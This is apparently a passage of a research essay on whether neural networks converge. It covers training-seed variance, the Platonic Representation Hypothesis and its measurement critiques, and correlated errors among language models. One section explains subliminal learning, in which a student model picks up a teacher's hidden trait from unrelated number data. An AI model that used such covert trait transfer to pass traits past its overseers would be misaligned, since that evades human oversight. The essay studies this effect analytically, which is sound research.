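Zhao and colleagues also tested an existing language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, each with different random weights in its last layers, and trained them on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero and others at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low scorers had mostly failed to learn the answer format, so the gap did not reflect a difference in knowledge. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, every copy learned the format. The copies shared most of their starting weights, so the experiment may understate how much fully separate runs would vary.

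Sometimes a training run that seems to lack an ability just learns it later than other runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs with different random seeds at each of the five PolyPythias model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after "1 … 9 1 … 8". All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but at different times, while some runs at smaller sizes never did.

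The ability appeared abruptly, when some of the model's attention heads began to draw on the right earlier tokens. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier version had failed mainly because its heads weren't drawing on the right tokens. A run that stops before this change could probably learn the task with more training. But stopping too early can't explain the results of the grammar experiment, where some networks had settled on a different rule.

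### The same picture with different neighbours

All these runs used gradient descent. The two networks that draw the same skull, one bred by people and one trained, show how much a different search process can matter. Kumar and colleagues started the trained network with the same layers and units as the bred one but new random weights, and it represented the skull's two sides as symmetrical only at its final output.

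The researchers then varied individual weights to see how each picture changed. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Most changes to that network still left an orderly skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions.

The two networks behave identically, but small changes to them have different results. A breeder who started from the first could soon produce a range of new faces, while one who started from the second would mostly get damaged skulls. Two minds can therefore behave identically and still differ in which other minds they could easily become.

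Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed random combinations of weights, which is evidence against the objection that the trained network might have a tidy structure that only appears when several weights change together. They also found it for two other pictures. A likely reason is that the breeders chose whatever interested them, which favours designs whose variations make sense to people, while ordinary training on one fixed picture does not favour such designs.

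It's unclear how far this applies to language models. The researchers report one possible sign of it in GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong each time. They acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but correct answers alone can't show whether the underlying computation is still fragmented.

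### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's starting point can also determine which of its behaviours change together. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect more closely.

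One proposed explanation is that unrelated outputs are entangled. Suppose that, in one model, the same hidden unit makes both the word "cat" and the digit 7 more likely. A teacher that favours cats then writes slightly more 7s. A student with the same weights learns to write more 7s by making that unit more active, and so comes to favour cats too. In a model from another seed, 7 might share a unit with "dog", and training on the same numbers would make it favour dogs instead.

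There is also a more general argument for teachers that acquired a trait through a small change Δ in their weights. Let g be the slope of one of the number outputs with respect to the weights. The trait shifts that output by about g · Δ. If a student has the teacher's original weights and takes a small training step to match the new output, its weights change by about

η(g · Δ)g

The dot product of this step with Δ is η(g · Δ)², which can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different slope g′, and g′ · Δ can be negative. Traits should therefore pass much more easily between models that share a starting point. Even then, a trait may not pass, because the step may leave the relevant behaviour unchanged.

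In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a restricted correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it has. One model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights freely.

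The effect also depended on context. The 50.4% came from tests that began with the same standard instructions as the training examples. With no instructions, the figure fell to 12.9%. A shared starting point is therefore not enough for a trait to pass between models. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of the training method, but that may not explain every case. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

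### What counts as the same network

Whether two runs ended in the same network depends partly on how one describes the networks. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) argues that separately trained networks often have the same geometry in different coordinates, which is why researchers can stitch them together. But different coordinates can't explain Mutlu's result, because CKA already ignores rotation and overall scale.

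Two algorithms for adding numbers on a circle, called the clock and the pizza, show that different computations can use the same geometry. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1. Both algorithms place each number on the clock face, 30 degrees per hour. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, so for 3 + 4 it adds 90 and 120 degrees to get 210, which is 7 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of half past three, and doubling that angle again gives 7. But the average of two points lies inside the circle, and the further apart they are, the closer it is to the centre. If α and β are the angles of the numbers to be added and γ is the angle of a possible answer, both algorithms can score that answer as

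k · cos(α + β − γ)

In the clock algorithm k is always 1. In the pizza algorithm it is |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is 0.97 for 3 + 4 but only 0.26 for 1 + 6, although both make 7. For 1 + 7 it is zero, because the points are directly opposite each other and their average is the centre. (With an odd number of hours, no two would be exactly opposite.)

The clock and pizza algorithms arrange the numbers in the same way and usually give the same answer, and one formula describes both. They differ in how they combine the numbers and in how strongly they favour the answer, so a little noise could make the pizza algorithm fail at 1 + 6 when the clock algorithm would not. This difference should matter to someone who has to predict the networks' mistakes, though it may not matter to a researcher who only wants to stitch two networks together.

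### A decisive experiment at large scale

The largest repeated runs that *PolyPythias* mentions are ten models with 7 billion weights each, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 and did not release. A decisive experiment would use larger models and vary the start in several ways. One group of runs would differ only by a tiny change to one weight, and another only in their seeds. For the first tenth of training, a third group would get different text and a fourth would get a different objective. After that, all the runs would have the same data and objective.

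The seeds would provide the baseline that Mutlu's study lacks. If runs with different early text ended no further apart than runs with different seeds, the early text would have had no more effect than a change of seed. Researchers could also remove the labels from the finished models and try to tell from behaviour or internal activity which early text each had received. If they did better than chance on models they had not used to develop the method, some effect of the early text would have lasted through training.

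Ten runs per group would be too few to find uncommon outcomes. If one run in ten learns a different rule, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. It would be hard to save money by letting runs share their early training, because the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that small changes matter most then.

The tests should include unfamiliar situations in which two rules that fit the training data give different answers. Researchers should choose these tests before the runs finish, so they can't pick whichever differences happen to appear. They should also compare the models at several points during the shared training to see whether any gap is still shrinking when that training ends.

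A last stage would measure which behaviours the models can still learn. Researchers would take a behaviour that is common in one group and rare in another, then train models from both groups to produce it in situations where they don't yet do so. If both needed about the same amount of training, the early difference would have changed how the models behaved at the end of their original runs but had little effect on what further training could teach them.

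## Whether better networks represent the world more alike

Training runs that start almost identically can produce networks with different weights and representations. Many researchers still expect networks to represent the world more alike as they improve. In the strongest version of this idea, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text end up with similar representations. The main evidence is a 2024 comparison of vision and language models. Several groups reanalysed it in 2026 and disagreed about what had converged.

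### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data, objective or architecture. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same dog. On this view, networks that learn enough from either images or text will recover much the same facts about the world.

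Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, single networks are learning more tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many. This is the contravariance principle applied to representations. Second, larger networks have more capacity. If there is a best representation, two small networks may miss it in different ways, while two large ones can both get close to it. Third, networks tend to find simple fits to their data, even when they are large enough to fit it in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

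The argument from capacity assumes that one representation is best. Braun and colleagues' linear networks could solve their task perfectly with a great many different representations, so extra capacity alone would not make such networks' representations more alike. They would converge only if something, such as the preference for simplicity, favoured one perfect solution over another.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which two kinds of data must lead to the same representation. Each learner there has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the best representation makes the dot product of two items a and b equal, up to a constant, to

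log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. If red and orange occur together twice as often as chance would predict, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose one learner sees images of events and another reads descriptions of the same events, with exactly one image and one description per event. Both learners then encounter the same frequencies, so they arrive at the same dot products.

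The researchers built one arrangement of colours from how often two colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models. All of them roughly matched how people perceive colours.

Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one, though. The sentence "a dog is running" fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no image easily conveys a belief in free speech. Networks can't converge completely if their data contain different information.

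### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how often two networks place the same items close together. Suppose a vision network sees photographs of five things and a language model reads captions for them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each network represent an item by a single number:

| Network | Rose | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car |
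|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Language | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Choose a number of neighbours, k, say 2. For each item, list the two nearest items in each network and count how many appear on both lists:

| Item | Nearest in vision | Nearest in language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | cat, dog | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, rose | 1 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
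| Horse | dog, cat | car, dog | 1 |
| Car | horse, dog | horse, dog | 2 |

The networks share 8 of a possible 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. Unrelated networks would also share some neighbours by chance. With n items, their expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here.

Centred kernel alignment, the CKA score that Mutlu used to compare digit classifiers, takes every pair of items into account. For each network, one subtracts the average activity and then fills a table with the dot product of every pair of items. If K and L are the two tables, then

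CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

When each item is represented by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows of numbers, which is 0.94 in this example.

The two measures can give very different results. If the car moves from 9 to 100 in one copy of the vision network and the rose moves from 0 to −100 in another, no item's two nearest neighbours change, so the overlap between the copies is 1. But their CKA is only 0.11, because the most distant items dominate it.

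Huh and colleagues had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a network's representation may not matter. That is a fair reason to compare nearest neighbours instead, but the evidence for convergence depended on the choice of measure from the beginning.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more tests represented the photographs more similarly than weaker models did. But 61 of the 78 were ResNets, an older design, and many of these had trained on unusual or artificial images. The variety among weak models may therefore come from their training images rather than their low ability.

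Their best-known experiment gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The researchers set k to 10, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. Agreement was higher still for CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images paired with text.

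The scores reached about 0.16, which means a vision model and a language model shared, on average, about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

Stitching separately trained networks together, as described earlier, gives a more practical sign of agreement. It has worked even when one network was trained on English and the other on French. Simon and colleagues include shared representations among the regularities that a scientific theory of deep learning should explain.

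### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations have not become more similar. Bigger networks are usually wider (more units in each layer) and deeper (more layers).

Wider networks tend to get higher CKA scores even when their activity is unrelated. Suppose the activity of two networks on n inputs is independent random noise, spread equally over d units in each network. Their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units, whereas the expected neighbour overlap is about 0.01 at any width. Real networks concentrate their activity in fewer directions, so width inflates their CKA less.

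If researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, depth inflates any measure of similarity, because deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Similarly, the average roll of one die is 3.5, but the highest of ten dice averages about 5.8.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by comparing the real score with scores from shuffled data:

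1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer correspond. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Convert the real score s into a calibrated one, max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

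For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1 and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that better networks are more alike in which items they place near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements also become more alike. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

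They consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Networks that have all the same distances must also have all the same neighbours, but the two copies of the toy vision network show that the reverse isn't always true.

### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself could have removed the trend in CKA. The problem arises when the best-matching layer is not the one with the highest chance score.

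Suppose each language model has two layers, and a vision model has one:

| Model | Layer 1, real (shuffled) | Layer 2, real (shuffled) | Calibrated best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.45 (0.40) | 0.17 |
| Large | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.10 |

The best real score comes from layer 1 in both models, and is 0.50 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger. The best shuffled score comes from layer 2, and rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Calibrating the best score therefore subtracts the chance match in layer 2 from the real match in layer 1, and the result falls as the model grows. When layer 1 is calibrated alone, its score rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

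Shi and colleagues found that the threshold in real models does follow the layer with the highest chance score. They measured how strongly the best CKA score rose with model size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rose and −1 that it always fell:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
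| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they calibrated a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, no trend changed direction. They also used a version of CKA whose chance score is zero in every layer, and calibration hardly changed its trend.

This shows that the disappearance of the trend is weak evidence against global convergence, but it doesn't show that global convergence is happening. Two of the four families had only three sizes, too few to establish a trend. The researchers also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they calibrated every pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed to −0.88.

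Gröger and colleagues' method remains a sound way to check whether two networks match better than chance in at least one pair of layers. It is poorly suited to testing whether the match improves with network size, because the threshold can also change with size for reasons unrelated to the match.

### Agreement on categories and on details

Neighbour overlap remains after calibration, but what it measures depends on the size of the collection. If a collection contains only two photographs of cars, any competent network will make them neighbours. With a million photographs, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision network may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

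Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding items to the original 1,024. With k at 10, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. The two models then shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though this was still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections, so large collections don't eliminate agreement in general.

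The overlap between vision and language held steady when the researchers scaled k with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, and two items can be that close simply because both depict cars. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it too measured agreement on broad categories.

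Shi and colleagues reply that keeping k at 10 in a larger collection compares networks at shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall. They measured how fast overlap falls in collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between two language models that differed only in their seeds. So the two groups mostly agree on the facts. Vision and language models share coarse structure but agree less on finer detail.

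Koepke and colleagues examined the detail more closely, using photographs from 1,000 labelled categories. They ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each network and compared the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. On CKA, a measure that mostly reflects the broad layout, it was 83–92%.

Short captions leave out much of a photograph, which could explain the gap. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise details differently, and don't merely lack information. That is plausible but uncertain, because another AI model wrote the captions, and its extra words may not have described the details that vision models use.

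They also checked whether agreement with vision models still rises as language models improve, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 items. It partly does if ability is measured by how well the models predict text or complete common-sense passages. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, newer models scored higher than older ones without agreeing more with vision models. But the experiment used only one family of vision models, and improving language and vision models together might raise agreement further.

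### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap uses only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all items and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which difference matters.

They chose the minimum spanning tree because they needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. This tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items. In the example with five items, both networks have the same four links: rose to cat, cat to dog, dog to horse, and horse to car. Their trees match completely, although their neighbour overlap is only 0.8.

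Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, larger models tended to agree more on both these trees and neighbours, even after calibration. You et al. concluded that convergence isn't limited to local neighbourhoods.

Shi and colleagues question that conclusion because the tree measure mostly repeats a local one. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the models they tested, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improves with model size.

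You and colleagues then required networks to agree on distances too, by reducing the credit for a shared link when its length differed between the networks. At one setting, a link that was 10% longer in one network counted as 0.39 of a full match. The average score at that setting fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some fall was inevitable because the new rule can only remove credit, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models shrank as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees.

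Vision and language models thus agree on coarse relationships in every collection these groups tested, but much less on exact distances. It is less certain that better models agree more, because the result can depend on how researchers process the activity before comparing it. The original method cut off extreme values. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, larger models agreed less with vision models, both on neighbours and on CKA.

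### Effects of the start and the objective

Shi and colleagues also tested how training conditions affect these measures. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent and ordinary initial weights, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours or CKA, whatever the finite amount of data. With weight decay or very small initial weights, close agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. This fits the earlier results on conserved quantities, which plain gradient descent preserves and weight decay erases. (Ziyin and Chuang's proof relies on noise in training to do a similar job.)

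The training objective can matter too. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a small mathematical model, two common objectives put distances in the same order but stretch them differently. Networks trained with either objective would then agree on every neighbour but not on CKA. However, among image networks trained on 500,000 pictures, all 64 pairs with different objectives fell short of the required agreement even on neighbours.

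These networks are much smaller than the ones in the Platonic experiments, so the differences between them might shrink in larger networks. Still, they show that training on a large amount of shared data is not always enough to produce a shared representation.

### Whether similar activity has the same content

Even perfect agreement between two networks might not show that they represent the same thing. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose some activity in a network occurs whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The activity could mean "dog", in which case the network sometimes makes mistakes, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the network is always right. Knowing that both animals cause the activity isn't enough to tell which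 interpretation is correct.

The same problem arises for two networks with identical activity. If both respond to a lifelike statue as they do to a dog, either they have mistaken the statue for a dog or they have correctly detected a dog-like pattern of light. Comparing the two networks doesn't show which, since they would match in either case.

Many philosophers try to explain what a state represents by what it does for the system that has it. In Nicholas Shea's theory, which Landau and Keren find useful for AI, a state gets its content from its role in successful behaviour, and it can acquire that role through learning. To work out what a network's activity represents, researchers would therefore need to trace how later parts of the network use that activity and what goes wrong when it is missing.

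The objection applies to the claim that networks are converging on reality, not to the measured agreement between them. It is compatible with a modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks find similar statistical patterns in their data.

### Comparing networks with brains

If the structure of the world leads both better networks and brains toward the same representation, then networks should become more like brains as they improve. Huh and colleagues cite many studies in which the activity of artificial networks resembles brain activity, and suggest that both face similar tasks and data. One study they cite found that the training data had a large effect on how closely a network matched the brain.

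*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether each of the factors that supposedly make networks converge, such as size, ability and training on several kinds of data, also predicts a closer match with human brain activity. A positive relation would support the idea that brains and networks approach the same representation. If networks kept improving at their tasks but stopped becoming more brain-like, that would count against it. This could happen, because a language model can improve by learning from far more text than anyone could read.

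Comparisons between networks and brains have the same measurement problems as comparisons between networks, and some extra ones. Researchers often predict brain activity from a weighted sum of a network's units. A network with more units gives them more weights to adjust, so it may fit the recordings better without working more like a brain. Gröger and colleagues cite research on this problem, and other research in which the choice of similarity measure affected which models looked most brain-like. A rise or levelling off in brain-likeness could therefore result from the measure, unless it appears with several measures and remains after calibration.

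### Shared neighbours without shared designs or goals

Neighbour overlap uses only a network's activity on a set of inputs. It contains no information about how the network produced that activity. One network could compute the positions of the five items in many small steps while another looked them up in a table, and their overlap would be 1. High overlap is therefore compatible with very different architectures. (Nor does it show that ability caused the likeness, because networks may agree simply because they learned from similar data.)

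These experiments reveal even less about goals. Suppose the two chess programs with opposite goals, described earlier, use the same network to rate moves. Every similarity measure in this section would give the two copies of that network a perfect score. Researchers who compared the whole programs, including the parts that choose moves, might notice a difference in activity, but they would still have to find out what it does.

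Agreement on neighbours could still help with that work, because it makes methods for reading one network's activity more likely to work on another. Researchers could then change parts of that activity in each network and watch what it does. This would test the network's goals, and comparing neighbours can't replace that test.

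## Whether AI systems are alike because they are capable or because they share data and design

Two language models may resemble each other because both are capable, or because both learned from the same text and follow the same published design. Only similarity that comes from capability would support the view that capable minds converge wherever they start. If shared text and design explain the similarity, today's AI systems are alike because they had nearly the same starting conditions.

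### What current architectures have in common

Most language models are still transformers. Their attention layers can compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000. State-space layers instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each new token. Doubling the length then only doubles the work, but the summary may lose a detail that attention could still look up. Mamba is a well-known design built from state-space layers, and hybrid models combine such layers with attention.

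DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has kept the transformer but changed how it handles long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses two compressed forms of attention. The model is also a mixture of experts, a network with many alternative blocks of weights, of which each token uses only a few. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 20 encoder layers and 20 decoder layers. Most of the tokens in a prompt skip the full decoder computation. All but the first two layers combine attention over the whole text with attention to a window of recent tokens. The main network has 552 billion weights, but the model uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

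Compressed attention and state-space layers both avoid keeping a full record of a long text. Transformers have therefore become somewhat more like state-space models, probably because memory is a tight limit for both.

But DeepSeek's engineers also inherited much of their design. DeepSeek-V4 keeps its predecessor's mixture of experts with minor adjustments, and follows that model in every detail its report doesn't specify. The transformer and Muon, the rule for updating the model's weights, both come from other researchers' papers. One company's models can't show whether separate companies converge on similar designs, and developers of proprietary models often don't disclose their architectures.

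### If rival designs do equally well

A fair comparison would give each architecture the same data and training computation. If one design outperformed the others by a margin that grew with scale, competition would push developers towards it wherever they began. If several did equally well, ability wouldn't require any one of them, and the transformer's popularity would be due more to history.

Some people argue that Mamba and other alternatives roughly match transformers without clearly beating them, so something they all share, such as the training data, must set the limit. Even if that is right, it implies only that the systems' abilities converge, not that their designs do. The limit could also come from training by gradient descent on human text, which all these designs share, in which case a very different kind of learner might do better.

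There is a little evidence that Mamba models can be roughly as accurate as transformers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared a Mamba model that has 7 billion weights with transformers of similar size, which they chose for having accuracy within 5% of the Mamba model's. They didn't equalise training computation. The comparison therefore shows only that a Mamba model can match the accuracy of some transformers of its size.

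### Other causes of likeness

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. If thousands of pages repeat a false claim, two models trained independently can both learn it.

Models also learn from one another's outputs. Developers sometimes train on these outputs deliberately, and AI-written text on the web can enter the training data unintentionally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that may involve such a link. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related, but a hidden connection seems far more likely than the models independently making almost identical mistakes.

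Engineers copy designs that work. If ten companies build on one published architecture, their use of the same design is closer to one discovery than to ten. Similarly, humans and plants share the enzyme ATP synthase because they share ancestors.

Hardware can favour a design too. An idea may win because it suits the available chips, even if another idea is better. AI researchers call this the hardware lottery. Suppose design A needs 100 units of computation to reach a given level of ability and design B needs only 60. If current chips run A at 50% of their top speed and B at 10%, then B takes three times as long. Developers will choose A, and chip makers will probably design their next chips for A as well. If the early chips had been different, the whole industry could have adopted B.

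### Shared mistakes

Right answers are a poor measure of likeness, because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they are otherwise independent, both are right 49% of the time and they pick the same wrong answer another 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so their expected agreement is 52%. If they agree on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the answers.

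Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable groups had higher κ. The trend held in all 14 subjects of one benchmark and in most tasks of another. One alternative measure, which compares probabilities but doesn't adjust for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes one source of likeness, but the models in the remaining pairs still shared much of their training text. Greater ability could make models more alike because they learn more from that text. Suppose the text contains 100 false claims, and a weak model learns each with probability 20% and a strong one with probability 80%. Two weak models will share about 4 false beliefs and two strong ones about 64. Models trained on separate texts with different false claims would share none, whether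 weak or strong. The trend is therefore consistent with ability causing convergence, but also with shared data causing it and ability only strengthening the effect.

The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of how to respond to users. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar examples, in which case shared data would again be the cause.

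Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15% each, two independent models will give the same answer to about 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong, as might two people who had never met.

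Kim and colleagues also estimated how agreement on errors depends on several features of a pair of models. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, which was less than a shared company added (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

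This is evidence that accuracy predicts similarity even between models from different companies with different architectures. But the features Kim and colleagues considered don't include how much training data two models share. Newer models tend to be more accurate, and they may also share more training data.

Faulty benchmarks could also produce some of the agreement. If the answer key is wrong for 30 questions out of 1,000, two models that answer every question correctly will be marked wrong on the same 30, with the same answers. These questions should mostly be among those the fewest models get right. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions, so this probably doesn't explain most of their trend. But their check averaged over models of all abilities, and the problem would be worst for the strongest models.

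### Changing the architecture but not the developer

Goel and colleagues used the Mamba model, from the Falcon family, to ask whether architecture or shared origin matters more. They compared it with a Falcon transformer and with transformers from two other families, Llama and Mistral:

| Pair | κ before instruction tuning | κ after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, different architecture | 0.06 | 0.11 |
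| Different family, same architecture | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Different family, different architecture | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

Before instruction tuning, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures. This fits Pope's claim that data matter more than architecture, and Goel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

The results after instruction tuning fit it less well, because the Falcon transformer then resembled the Llama and Mistral transformers more than it resembled the Falcon Mamba model. Goel and colleagues think instruction tuning may be responsible, but the Mamba model was also instruction-tuned and remained much less like Llama and Mistral. Perhaps transformers respond to such training in similar ways, or perhaps the Mamba model was tuned on different examples. The test included only one Mamba model, so it can't settle this.

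### Similar answers to open questions

Requests with no correct answer leave models more room to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

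Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short English sentences about time. They found that answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed. The lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what one would expect from models with different ideas.

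The objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of the pairs with different ideas. But that test compared repeated answers from the same model, so it is evidence that a model's answers resemble each other, not that different models give similar answers.

A simpler count gives better evidence that models from many developers tend to use the same metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original study.

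The river is also an old human metaphor, which Schaeffer and colleagues trace to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may have learned it from people. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether models are more uniform than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

Models can also give less common answers when asked for them. Across twelve topics, asking more pointedly for something original reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. Agreement on a default answer therefore shows what models are likely to do, but doesn't show the full range of what they can do.

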